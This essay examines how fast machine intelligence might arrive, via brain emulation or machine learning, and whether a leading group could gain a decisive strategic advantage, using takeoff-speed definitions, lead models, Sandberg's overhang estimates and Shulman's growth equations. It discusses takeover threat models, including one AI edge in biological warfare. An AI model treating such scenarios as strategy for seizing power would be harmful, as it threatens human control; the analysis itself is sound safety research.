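# Abrupt and gradual transitions to machine intelligence and the balance of power between groups and countries

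## What is being asked about speed, leads and power

Machine intelligence means computer systems that can do the work of human minds, including that of scientists and engineers. Researchers have discussed two routes to it. Whole brain emulation would scan a particular human brain in fine detail and run a working software copy of it, called an emulation, or em. The other route is to build AI without copying a brain. At present that mostly means machine learning, in which a program picks up its skills by training on large amounts of data. The economist Robin Hanson, who has long argued that the change will be gradual, expected emulations to come first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that looks less likely now than it did in 2008, because machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. Ems are still useful for reasoning because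 we know roughly what one could do, namely the job of the person it copies.

Either way the result is software, unlike engines, factories and human experts. Training a surgeon takes decades, and the thousandth takes as long as the first. Once one machine can do a surgeon's thinking, the next thousand cost little more than the computers they run on, and they could all start at once if enough computers already exist (a "hardware overhang"). The change in costs would be especially sharp with ems. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives his reason: progress depends on expensive scanning and image interpretation before the first human-level emulation, but afterwards people can improve the system mostly by changing software.

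Researchers disagree about how much follows from AI being easy to copy. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's), from the research group AI Impacts, points out that almost every product takes a great deal of effort to make once and much less to make again. Anyone can copy a new audio player onto millions of machines without dramatic effect, because on each machine it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. On this view, copying can amplify a jump in ability that has some other cause, but can hardly produce one. That seems right about suddenness, but it does less to show that machine minds are an ordinary product, because copies of a good machine researcher could do research, while audio players can't design better audio players. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*,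 a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to substitute for human research labour would probably compress decades of progress into years or months.

If one group gets machine intelligence before everyone else, will it end up dominating the rest? People often treat this as a question of whether "takeoff", the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, will be fast or slow, which combines several things that can vary separately.

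### Duration, shape, lead and outcome

The duration of the transition is the time from the first machines that can replace skilled human minds to an economy that runs mainly on them. The transition is abrupt if it ends before rivals can adapt or catch up, and gradual if they have time to see it, copy it and respond, even if growth becomes very fast by past standards. The same duration can therefore be abrupt for one rival and gradual for another. Two years might be abrupt for a government that needs five to build a chip factory, but gradual for a laboratory that can hire the leader's staff within a month.

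Whether progress jumps is a separate question from how long a transition takes. AI Impacts measures a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same improvement. By this measure, chess programs made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in the history of technology. The group had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. A transition without a jump can still be short. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a transition to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. A jump can also be followed by a long transition. The first working em, or brain emulation, might arrive as a complete surprise and then take decades to matter if running it needed a warehouse of computers.

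Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a mixed path, on which AI transforms the world gradually until some system crosses a threshold of generality, after which things move very quickly. It quotes the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who thinks that if a fast takeoff happens at all, it will probably happen when the world is already well into a slow one. The leader would then be pulling away from rivals who also have powerful AI, which is very different from a single highly intelligent machine competing against today's world.

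A lead can be measured in time or in capability. A time lead is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and a capability lead is how much more the leader can do today. A six-month lead can be trivial or enormous in capability, depending on how much changes in six months.

The last question is how power is shared at the end. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* gives his definition as a superiority, in technology and in other respects, great enough to make "complete world domination" possible for whoever holds it. The holder might not use it, but if it did, the result could be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy,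 from inside or outside, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone had reason to enforce on everyone else. It therefore does not require a winner, and states could agree to form one however gradual the transition had been.

The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers remain. This outcome could still be bad, since competition among copies of machine intelligences might push wages down to subsistence. The speed of the transition does not by itself determine which outcome occurs. If two groups completed an abrupt transition in the same week, the world would be multipolar, at least for a time.

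### How fast is a slow takeoff?

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. Grace, who wrote the summary, did not find the argument convincing.

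Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades, so a five-year takeoff is "moderate" for Bostrom and "slow" for them. They also let the end point be either AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas or a world where AI does almost all economically productive work. A laboratory could reach the first point well before any economy reached the second.

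The most widely used test of takeoff speed measures the machines' effect on world output rather than the machines themselves. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) called a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should be complete before the first two-year doubling begins. To check the rule against historical estimates of world output, AI Impacts generalised it to say that whenever the economy doubles in *n* years, it should already have completed a doubling in 4*n* years or less.

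Even a "slow" takeoff is fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 percent a year, while an economy growing at 3 percent takes more than twenty-three years to double. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is the sum of human and AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, from 1/81 to 1/27, 1/9, 1/3, 1 and 3, the total grows by about 2 percent, 7 percent, 20 percent, 50 percent and 100 percent. Over the four years before the last step the total rises by 98 percent, and a little growth in human output would carry it past a doubling, so this path counts as slow. A finance ministry that first noticed the change when growth reached 7 percent would have two years before the one-year doubling began.

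By "slow takeoff", Christiano meant a sequence in which AI has a larger effect on the world sooner, because very powerful systems come before incredibly powerful ones and are already changing the economy and military affairs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that the decisive change could come abruptly, objected to using world output as the measure in an exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He said world output tends to stay on trend, and he expected it to grow around 5 percent a year right up until an AI suddenly ended the human economy. He argued, for example, that designing a vaccine already takes about a day and the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so cutting the design time to an hour would have no measurable economic effect.

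Part of the objection can be accepted without sharing Yudkowsky's expectation. If regulation and slow adoption keep capable systems out of the economy, a group can build a large private lead while output stays on trend. A measure based on output would miss that lead, which matters for questions about power. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy (a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving) measures ability instead. It estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Astral Codex Ten gives his answer as about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. This is also often called slow takeoff, a label Davidson considers a misnomer.

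### Who is ahead of whom

It also matters who has a lead over whom. Suppose five firms in one country are spaced a month apart, and the best firm anywhere else is a year behind the last of them. That country has a large lead over other countries, but none of its firms is far ahead of the next. If instead a single firm is two years ahead of everyone, its home country looks dominant from abroad, but the more pressing inequality may be between the firm and its own government, or between the faction that controls the machines and everybody else.

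Bostrom's note on singletons lists a state, an elite group and an individual as possible holders of a decisive technological advantage, but some of these are easier to imagine than others. In the discussion under her *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) considered the suggestion that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atom bombs. She found this plausible for the country, which already made up a large fraction of the world, but thought any small group involved would have had a hard time doing the same. In the same discussion, Christiano argued that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would still have only a modest fraction of world output. After a 1,000-fold rise, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by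 force than to get away with stealing everyone else's.

A state already has an army, a tax base and a territory, while a firm has to acquire equivalents or persuade a state to lend them. So the same capability lead gives a firm less independence than it gives a large country. A faction inside a government falls in between, since it may be able to use the state's institutions without building its own.

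### Comparing the lead with the transition

The basic argument linking speed to power compares the time each group's transition takes, D, with the leader's head start, L. If the leader begins at time zero, it finishes at D, while the follower begins at L and finishes at L + D. The leader therefore finishes before the follower begins only when L is greater than D.

A leader with a six-month head start finishes a one-month transition five months before the follower starts. If the transition lasts five years, the leader is a tenth of the way through when the follower starts, and both are in transition for the next four and a half years.

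Suppose, for illustration, that a group's capability grows a thousandfold over its transition, at a steady percentage rate, and then levels off. While both groups are in transition, the leader's capability is 1,000^(L/D) times the follower's. If L is at least D, the ratio reaches 1,000.

| Transition (D), with a six-month head start | Follower's position when the leader finishes | Largest capability ratio |
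|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Five months from starting | 1,000 to 1 |
| 6 months | Just starting | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1 year | Half the time still to go | About 32 to 1 |
| 5 years | A tenth of the time still to go | About 2 to 1 |

The lead in time is the same in every row, but it gives a larger advantage in capability when the transition is more abrupt. This is why people who worry about one group dominating the world worry so much about abrupt transitions.

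In the same calculation, the leader's full advantage lasts for the lead minus the length of the transition (L − D), so it can never last longer than the lead, however short the transition. With a six-month lead and a one-month transition, the leader holds its full thousandfold advantage from the end of month one to the end of month six, when the follower starts its transition. The follower catches up by the end of month seven. To stay ahead, the leader must use its six-month lead to do something with lasting effects, or keep improving past the point where it levels off in the model.

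L also depends on which two competitors are compared. Suppose the transition takes six months, the leading firm is two months ahead of its nearest competitor, and the leading country is a year ahead of the next. The country then finishes before any foreign rival begins, while the transitions of its own firms overlap. Descriptions of the country as dominant and its industry as competitive could both be accurate.

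All this assumes that both groups have the same D and that L stays fixed. In practice, the follower may narrow the gap by learning from the leader, or the leader may use its new machines to move further ahead.

It also assumes that being ahead brings power. Some writers treat this as close to obvious. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay on competition between the United States and China, says that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. But L greater than D is only a condition about time, and it takes a separate argument to show that meeting it leads to control of other people's territory. It is also not clear that the condition is necessary. Sotala argues that an AI might need only a small edge in one crucial field, such as biological warfare, if attack there is easier than defence. According to a reader's summary of Bostrom's fifth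 chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom thought the leading project could gain a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff.

The remaining assumption is that the follower waits for its own start date, whatever it sees the leader doing. A real follower might buy or steal the technology, threaten the leader, or seize the leader's computers if they are within reach. How much it can do depends partly on how gradual progress was before the transition. Issawiki's tentative reconstruction of Christiano's position is that the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the winner's, so they can fight back somewhat effectively during the short time they need to reach the winner's present level.

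## What makes the arrival of machine intelligence abrupt or gradual

How much notice a follower gets depends largely on which missing ingredient arrives last. Brain emulation is the clearest example, because researchers can list what an emulation, or em, requires. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes three capabilities. The first is scanning a brain in enough detail to record the structures that matter. The second is turning the scan into a working model, which requires knowing how each type of cell behaves and how the connections between cells change. The third is having computers powerful enough to run the model. An em can't exist until all three are ready, and any that are ready early will normally keep improving until the last one arrives.

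Money speeds up some of this work more than the rest. Computers get cheaper whether or not anyone wants ems, because people buy them for many other reasons. Scanning is largely a matter of scale, so a rich project could speed it up by running more microscopes side by side. Sandberg and Bostrom thought neuroscience would respond less to investment. A bigger budget pays for more experiments, but researchers still don't know which one will reveal the missing rule.

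### If computers come last

If the scans and cell models were ready while computers were still too expensive to emulate a human brain, researchers would emulate small animal brains first. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, expects this to give everyone plenty of warning of human emulation.

The first human em might then need a billion-dollar computer. It might also be slow, since running an em at a tenth of human speed takes only about a tenth of the computing power. Such an em would be a major scientific achievement but far too expensive to employ. Sandberg estimates that ems would begin to compete with people at a cost of very roughly $1 million each. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would take about twenty years to fall from a billion dollars to a million, and rivals would have most of that time to build their own ems.

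Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary* quotes a similar scenario from Hanson, in which news of a very expensive success attracts enormous investment, and a project starts selling ems only once they cost much less than the wages of some profession. Hanson expected regulatory approval and the reorganisation of workplaces to take further months or years. Adoption would be slow for any em, but the wait for prices to fall depends on computers still being expensive when the first em works.

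### If cell models or scans come last

Suppose the computers and scans are ready, but neuroscientists still don't know, say, how connections between cells change during learning. Progress on a problem like this is hard to measure from outside. Sandberg notes that the breakthrough could come long after society had given up on the field. The em would then run on hardware that had become cheap years before.

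If scanning came last, sufficient hardware would also already exist, but outsiders could follow progress more easily by counting microscopes and measuring how much tissue each one processes. The scarcity of scans is more worrying. Sandberg suggests that a few scanned brains might serve as templates for many ems. Whoever held those scans would control the supply of machine workers, at least until someone else finished one.

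The longer the cell models take, the more computing the same money buys when they are ready. Suppose $1 million of computers is just enough to run one em at human speed, and the price of computing halves every two years. If the cell models take another twenty years instead of being ready at that point, $1 million will buy about a thousand times as much computing by the time they are finished.

| Years after the first working em | Ems per $1 million of computers, if computers came last | Ems per $1 million of computers, if cell models came last |
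|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | About 1,000 |
| 2 | 2 | About 2,000 |
| 10 | 32 | About 32,000 |
| 20 | About 1,000 | About 1,000,000 |

Growth after the first em is equally fast in both worlds and differs only in its starting point. A laboratory with $100 million of computers begins with a hundred ems in one world and a hundred thousand in the other. It could instead run fewer ems faster. At a thousand times human speed, an em would live through a year in under nine hours, if the work of simulating a brain can be divided well enough among many processors.

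A hardware overhang shortens the transition (D) without changing the head start (L). A one-year lead is worth little when each em costs about as much as the person it replaces, but a great deal when ems cost a thousandth as much and no one else has any.

The example assumes that the leader can get hold of the computers. Even if computers are cheap, other customers will be using most of them. A firm that had to order new chips would wait for factories to make them, while a government could requisition existing machines and a cloud company could redirect its own. The same overhang might therefore be much more useful to some groups than to others.

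### Why an early arrival might be softer

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) used this reasoning to draw a conclusion about dates. Several AI researchers had argued that cheap hardware would exceed the human brain's processing power within a few decades and that the software would probably follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Shulman and Sandberg asked how much spare hardware there would be when the software first worked.

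In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, Sandberg argued that machine intelligence will arrive more abruptly if its software is hard to write. (A "singularity" is the upheaval that machine intelligence might set off.) If the software is easy, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford to run it. The first system will fill one of the world's best computers, leaving little capacity for copies, and growth will at first be about as fast as hardware growth. If the software is hard, computers will pass the necessary level and keep improving for years before the breakthrough, which could then lead to a very rapid intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which machines do the research. Sandberg thought it hard to make a coherent case for an arrival that was both late and smooth.

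In the forty years since 1970, computing capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. This was the evidence that software was the harder part. Sandberg attributed the slower progress to the fact that some research has to happen in sequence. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten, because they have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

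The argument also assumes that hardware keeps improving throughout the wait and that unfinished software is nearly useless. If chips stopped getting better in 2035 and the software arrived in 2060, the overhang might be small. If incomplete AI were already doing half the world's office work, it would be using the spare computers, and the finished version would replace something almost as good. If either assumption is false, a late arrival could still be gradual.

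Sandberg worried that a sudden breakthrough would leave most societies unprepared and give the leader reasons to cut corners on safety. One remedy he proposed was to work harder on scanning and neuroscience now, so that brain emulations would arrive while computers were still the bottleneck. He acknowledged the risk that neuroscientists might get stuck and available computing power would keep growing anyway.

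### What Sandberg's model found

In 2014 Sandberg tried to estimate whether computing power, scanning or neuroscience would be the last ingredient ready for a brain emulation, or em. He generated 100,000 random scenarios, each with a level of detail at which a project would have to simulate the brain, a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for computing power based on past data. He assumed that serious brain-scale research would begin at some point within thirty years and that scanning would take about a decade from then, with a standard deviation of ten years. He used a standard deviation of thirty years for neuroscience. The em arrived when the slowest of the three was ready.

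Computers came last in 56 percent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. In scenarios that produced an em, the median date was 2064. But when Sandberg used older data on computing costs, neuroscience came last most often, in 51 percent of scenarios, followed by computers in 32 percent and scanning in 17 percent. Because the result depends on which cost data is used, the model can't establish which will come last. Sandberg also said to treat its predictions very skeptically, since it mostly combines his own guesses.

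The model is more useful for showing how large an overhang might be. Sandberg counted how many ems $1 million would buy when they first arrived. When computers came last, the model's design restricted the answer to between a thousandth of an em and one em. When scans or neuroscience came last, the most common results were below a thousand ems, but the upper quartile was several billion. Sandberg was unsure how much weight to give the scenarios with very large overhangs, which occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough follows a long period of progress in computing.

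He also estimated energy use, though he left its cost out of the model. Most scenarios needed far more power per em than a biological brain, and some needed more than the world's current electricity production. A lack of generating capacity could therefore hold back the first ems even where chips are affordable, which makes the transition look even more gradual in the case where computers are the last requirement to be met.

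The 2010 argument holds the required computing power fixed, so late software leads to a computing overhang and an abrupt arrival. In the model, however, ems delayed by neuroscience or scanning tended to arrive earlier than ems delayed by a lack of computing power. This is partly because the model assumes that research starts within thirty years, and partly because nobody knows how much computing power an em needs. Ems may be late because brains turn out to need very large computers, in which case there is no overhang. A late date is therefore weak evidence for an abrupt arrival. The price of computing relative to what an em needs would be a much better guide, if that requirement could be estimated.

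Hanson liked the exercise but objected to the cost curve. Sandberg had fitted an S-shaped curve to computing power, so the cost of computing falls for a while and then reaches a floor. In the version Hanson read, costs approached this floor by about 2040, and in many scenarios ems never became affordable. Hanson found it very hard to believe that artificial computing would permanently stop getting cheaper while it still cost far more than biological computing. He added that capping the budget forever amounts to assuming that economic growth will stop too.

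He seems right about the long run, but a model without the floor would not necessarily show more abrupt transitions. Sandberg's last version of the paper includes a run with a pure exponential curve that never flattens out. In that run, the median arrival was later, at 2115, computers were generally the last ingredient, and overshoots were mild, because the exponential followed the slower long-term trend in computing while the S-shaped curve picked up the faster progress since 2000. A steeper exponential would have the opposite effect and leave neuroscience or scanning as the bottleneck more often. How abrupt the transition is depends much more on how fast computing improves over the next few decades than on whether it ever stops improving.

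### The quality threshold

Cheap hardware makes an arrival abrupt only if the technology was of little use shortly beforehand. Hanson accepted that this could be true of whole brain emulations (ems) when he debated Yudkowsky in 2011. By his own account, he opposed the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had (*Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, 2011). But when Yudkowsky described emulation as a technology that people all over the world would be developing, with a very sharp threshold in how well the resulting em ran, Hanson replied "Exactly" (quoted in Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*).

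A brain model might have to reach a threshold of accuracy before it is useful. A small systematic error in billions of cells might produce seizures or noise rather than a slightly less capable worker. A team could get most of the biology right and have nothing to sell, then fix the last error and have a model that works as a competent engineer.

A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, gives a deeper reason why emulation might arrive abruptly. Engineers usually design a technology piece by piece, and it improves as they learn, but an emulation project would in effect copy a finished design from evolution. The comment compares this to an advanced civilisation keeping its nanotechnology locked up nearby. Gradual progress in picking locks would bring no nanotechnology until the door opened, and then a great deal at once.

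Hanson agreed only that the usefulness of ems would increase in a step. Issawiki overstates his answer by describing it as an admission that ems would lead to a sudden local takeoff. If computers are expensive when a project reaches the step, the project gets one working em and high electricity costs. A takeover would need both the step and an overhang of cheap computing power, and probably other conditions too.

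The threshold might also be less sharp than both men supposed. The reading group's summary of Bostrom mentions lower-fidelity brain emulations (ems) that can do only some human tasks. An emulated piece of visual cortex might sell as an image-recognition system, and the revenue would fund the next piece. Christiano generally expects a crude version of any technology before a good one, and Issawiki raises the question of whether he would say the same about ems. Nobody can test this yet because no nearly accurate human em exists.

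### How rare are technological jumps?

An abrupt jump in machine intelligence may seem unlikely if most technologies improve smoothly. AI Impacts searched history for comparable jumps, and by 2020 it had found many more than the five or so it had counted earlier. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 38 trends and identifies ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Another 53 events were smaller or less clear.

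AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found at least one large, clear jump in about 32 percent of the trends it examined. It describes this figure as at best an upper bound for technology in general, because the group chose trends it thought likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 percent.

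The average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, clear jump in any year, or about 2 percent over twenty years. But roughly 14 percent of the progress in an average trend came in such jumps. The 14 percent figure is more relevant to whether a particular level of ability will arrive in a jump or by small steps, though both figures come from trends that looked jumpy to begin with.

The individual cases are more informative about ems than the averages are. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they had no effect on the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first machine flew at about 30 miles per hour. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. By 1919, when an aeroplane finally had the range, it averaged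 around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but that speed couldn't be used to cross the Atlantic until engineers had extended their range. Computing power could build up in the same way, unused for ems, while neuroscientists work on cell models.

This is the best reply to the argument from rarity. A low average is a sensible starting point when we know nothing else about a technology, but we know that emulation resembles several of the exceptions. Intercontinental missiles also fit the pattern, because a missile can't travel that far without going extremely fast. The reply is incomplete, though, because Grace leaves open whether this kind of threshold is common, and nobody seems to have counted the technologies that passed one without a jump.

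AI Impacts has a more direct argument against jumps in economic value. If crossing a threshold would bring a huge payoff, investors will spend heavily to cross it early, and the first product to cross it will be very expensive. The product is much better but also costs much more, so value for money barely jumps. Nuclear weapons may be an example. They represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit weight of explosive, but weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

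For ems, this argument works well when money can buy the missing ingredient. Investors could pay for a billion-dollar computer years before ems became cheap, which would produce the expensive, gradual start described earlier. The argument is much weaker if the missing ingredient is an idea about how cells behave, because investors can't reliably speed up its discovery, and computers keep getting cheaper until someone has it.

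Even a real jump may take a while to matter. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was about 2,000 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message, but it worked for only about a month, and the next working cable came eight years later. But 15 of the 38 trends changed their rate of progress sharply at some point, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump often signals further fast progress.

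### Where brain emulation stands

Human brain emulation is still a long way off. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is the first comprehensive update since the 2008 roadmap. It reviews brain recording, wiring maps and simulation in five species, from a worm with about 300 neurons to humans with 86 billion. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation. One of the project's founders now thinks it plausible that human-scale emulation will happen within a lifetime.

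The worm *C. elegans* is a small test of the last-ingredient argument. Biologists published a complete map of its nervous system in 1986, and computers have for decades been powerful enough to simulate its 302 neurons at the levels of detail that researchers usually consider. But researchers did not have adequate models of its cells. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom noted that detailed measurements of how the cells behave electrically were still lacking, probably because the cells are so small and hard to study. There is still no faithful emulation of the whole animal.

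A single worm is limited evidence. For the human brain all three ingredients are missing, and scanning alone would be a huge industrial project. But investment supports the same conclusion. The AI industry is paying for rapid growth in computing, while only a few hundred people work on emulation, so there could be a large surplus of computing power when someone completes the biology. Machine learning is more likely to reach human-level ability first, though. Ems would then arrive in an economy that already had machine minds, and would matter less to the balance of power.

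### The same test for machine learning

Machine learning does not depend on brain scanning, and its progress has followed computing power much more closely than Sandberg's evidence from 2010 suggested. Developers have made better systems largely by training bigger models on more data with more chips, while steadily improving their methods. They use about as much computing power as they can afford. On Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, machine intelligence should therefore arrive gradually, with little spare hardware.

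Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a developer with barely enough computers to train a system already has enough to run a great many copies. This complication doesn't arise with ems. A rough estimate of the number of copies starts with tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Training on one token takes about three times as much computation as producing one, because in training the program also has to work backwards through its answer to adjust itself. A bigger model needs more computation for both in the same proportion, so its size doesn't affect the estimate.

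Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. At the same efficiency, the same computers could then generate about 900 billion tokens a day. If the model needed a million tokens to do a skilled person's daily work, it could do the work of 900,000 people. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, and a model that thinks at length would need more tokens for the same job. If each of these factors reduced this number tenfold, the model could still do the work of 9,000 people. An em project with just enough hardware to run one em would get only one worker, because the person whose brain was emulated had already done the equivalent of training.

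AI Impacts considered an argument of this kind in about 2018 and replied, as it did to the general argument about copying, that each new copy only replaces slightly worse software. This seems largely right for machine learning so far. Developers release new models often, people find uses for imperfect ones, and thousands of copies of the previous model are already at work when the next one arrives. The first working em, by contrast, may have no previous model to replace. AI Impacts said it was more likely to have missed a stronger form of this argument than of the general one about copying.

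A stronger form of the argument might start from jobs that need several abilities at once. Suppose a driving program notices cyclists much better than people do but can't drive in snow. It can't replace the driver until someone fixes the snow problem, at which point its superhuman ability to notice cyclists also comes into use. AI Impacts answers that people can usually supply the missing ability and use the machine for what it does well, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But it concedes that speed is different, because a human driver can't use the speed of a computer that is very fast but can't drive safely.

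A small improvement in AI can cause an abrupt speedup when it removes the last step that needs a person, and this matters most in research. If a system can do nine steps of a project in an hour but needs a person for the tenth, which takes a week, the project still takes about a week. Once a slightly better system can do the tenth step too, the project might take little more than an hour. When the project is itself AI research, the gain helps produce the next system. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

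## How machine researchers can widen the leader's advantage

Once machines do the research, the leading laboratory has better researchers as well as a better product, which might turn a small lead into a large one. Carl Shulman made this argument in November 2008, in a debate with Hanson and others on the blog Overcoming Bias.

Shulman started from Hanson's scenario, in which a project begins selling ems once they are cheaper than the people in some profession. He pointed out that the project would need skilled workers too, and could run another copy of one of its own engineers for less than hiring someone would cost. The copy could run at high speed while it studied whatever it didn't know. A few thousand people of mixed ability had brought the software this far and were still making progress, so the useful ideas would not have run out. A government that backed the project could give it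 a large share of the country's servers, enough to run many millions of copies.

### Shulman's growth model

Shulman described the process with three quantities. The stock of research, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that people and ems have spent improving the em software. The hardware, *h*, is the amount of computing the project has. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of em researchers that one unit of computing can run. Efficiency depends on *s*, because past research is what made the software efficient. The project has *h* × *e* researchers, and each adds one researcher-year per year, so

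ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman didn't choose a formula for *e*, but a convenient one is e = c × s^b, where *c* is a constant and *b* measures how strongly efficiency responds to research. Each time the stock of research, *s*, doubles, the number of ems a computer can run doubles *b* times. For example, doubling the efficiency takes four times as much research if *b* is 1/2, while doubling the research quadruples the efficiency if *b* is 2.

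Starting from a stock s₀, the equation has three kinds of solution:

- For *b* below 1, s = [s₀^(1−b) + (1−b)hct]^(1/(1−b)). Research keeps accumulating, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- For *b* equal to 1, s = s₀ × exp(hct). The stock doubles at regular intervals of ln 2/(hc).
- For *b* above 1, s = [s₀^(1−b) − (b−1)hct]^(−1/(b−1)). Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the stock becomes infinite at time T = s₀^(1−b) / ((b−1)hc).

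T is better read as a date by which the equation must have stopped being true, because any real project would run short of something else before it reached infinity.

Suppose a project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of past work and enough computers to run 1,000 ems. If the software never improved, these ems would take ten years to double the stock of research. The table shows how much more efficient the software becomes when it does improve.

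| *b* | Efficiency after five years, original computers | Efficiency after five years, ten times the computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.25 times the starting level | 3.5 times |
| 1 | 1.65 times | About 148 times |
| 2 | 4 times | Infinite after one year |

With *b* at 2, the original computers would also reach infinity, but only after ten years. Ten times the hardware always makes the same history happen ten times faster, because *h* and *t* appear in the solutions only as a product. Five years on the larger machines therefore equal fifty on the smaller ones. The extra forty-five years add little when returns to research are low, but a great deal when they are high.

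Only *b* = 1 gives steady doubling, so Shulman was right that steady doubling would require *e* to be a very specific function of *s*. He also said that the function would have to be different for each value of *h*, but *b* = 1 gives steady doubling with any amount of hardware. Ten times the computers would shorten the doubling time in the example from about seven years to about eight months, and the project would need a different *c* only if it had to double at the same rate as before.

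Shulman also thought that diminishing returns might absorb the gains on a small hardware base, while a large one would set off an explosion. In his equation, though, *b* determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, and the amount of hardware doesn't affect this. But hardware does affect how soon an explosion comes, which matters in a race. A tenfold hardware overhang would cut the length of the transition (D) to a tenth. If a rival will arrive in three years, an explosion ten years away doesn't help the leader much, but the overhang would bring it forward to the end of the first year.

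### What happens to the lead

Suppose two projects have the same computers and the same *b*, and one starts a year before the other. The follower reaches every level one year after the leader, whatever the value of *b*. So machine researchers don't by themselves lengthen a time lead, though they can greatly change how much advantage it gives.

With the original computers, the leader has accumulated 10 or 11 percent more research than the follower when the follower starts. If *b* is 1/2, this gap shrinks to about 8 percent over the next five years. If *b* is 1, it stays the same. If *b* is 2, the leader has twice as much research as the follower after nine years and eleven times as much about eleven months later, although the follower is still only a year behind.

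To gain time as well, the leader needs something the follower lacks, most obviously more computers. If the leader doubled its hardware while the follower's stayed the same, the leader would finish each stage in half the time, and its lead would grow with every stage. Much of the 2008 debate was therefore about money, and whether the first project to have ems could buy more research with it than anyone else.

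### The dispute over the cost of research

Hanson accused Shulman of a basic economic confusion. He argued that a project that can sell ems for more than they cost to make will become wealthy and can spend that wealth on research, but so can anyone else who is wealthy. Being good at making ems doesn't necessarily make the project better at finding ways to make them cheaper. Yudkowsky replied that the leader would use its ems to do em research, so whoever started with the cheapest ems would get the cheapest research. The leader would get its researchers at cost while others paid the market price, and this advantage would compound.

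Hanson answered that the real cost of using an em is its opportunity cost, which is the rent the owner could have charged for it. Suppose an em engineer costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $60. If the leader keeps the em in its own laboratory, it gives up the $60 an hour that a customer would pay. Hanson added that if supplying yourself at cost were a big advantage, firms would form large cooperatives to get it. In practice, conglomerates are usually less efficient than smaller firms, unless combining brings other big savings.

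Hanson's accounting is correct if the leader rents ems to everyone, including its rivals, but the leader might prefer not to. Shulman argued that selling the technology would mean losing sole control of it, because intellectual property is not secure, and competition would then drive down the returns. An owner who cared only about profit would do better to keep the technology private for a while and improve it. Its rivals would then be unable to rent em engineers and might have to pay a human $150 an hour. The leader would still give up $60 an hour in rent by using its own em, but that is less than a rival would pay for the same work. Yudkowsky was right that the leader could have an advantage, but it would come from keeping rivals out of the market, not from low running costs alone. If there were millions of ems, the leader would also give up less rent on each one by keeping them, because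 renting them all out at once would push the rent down.

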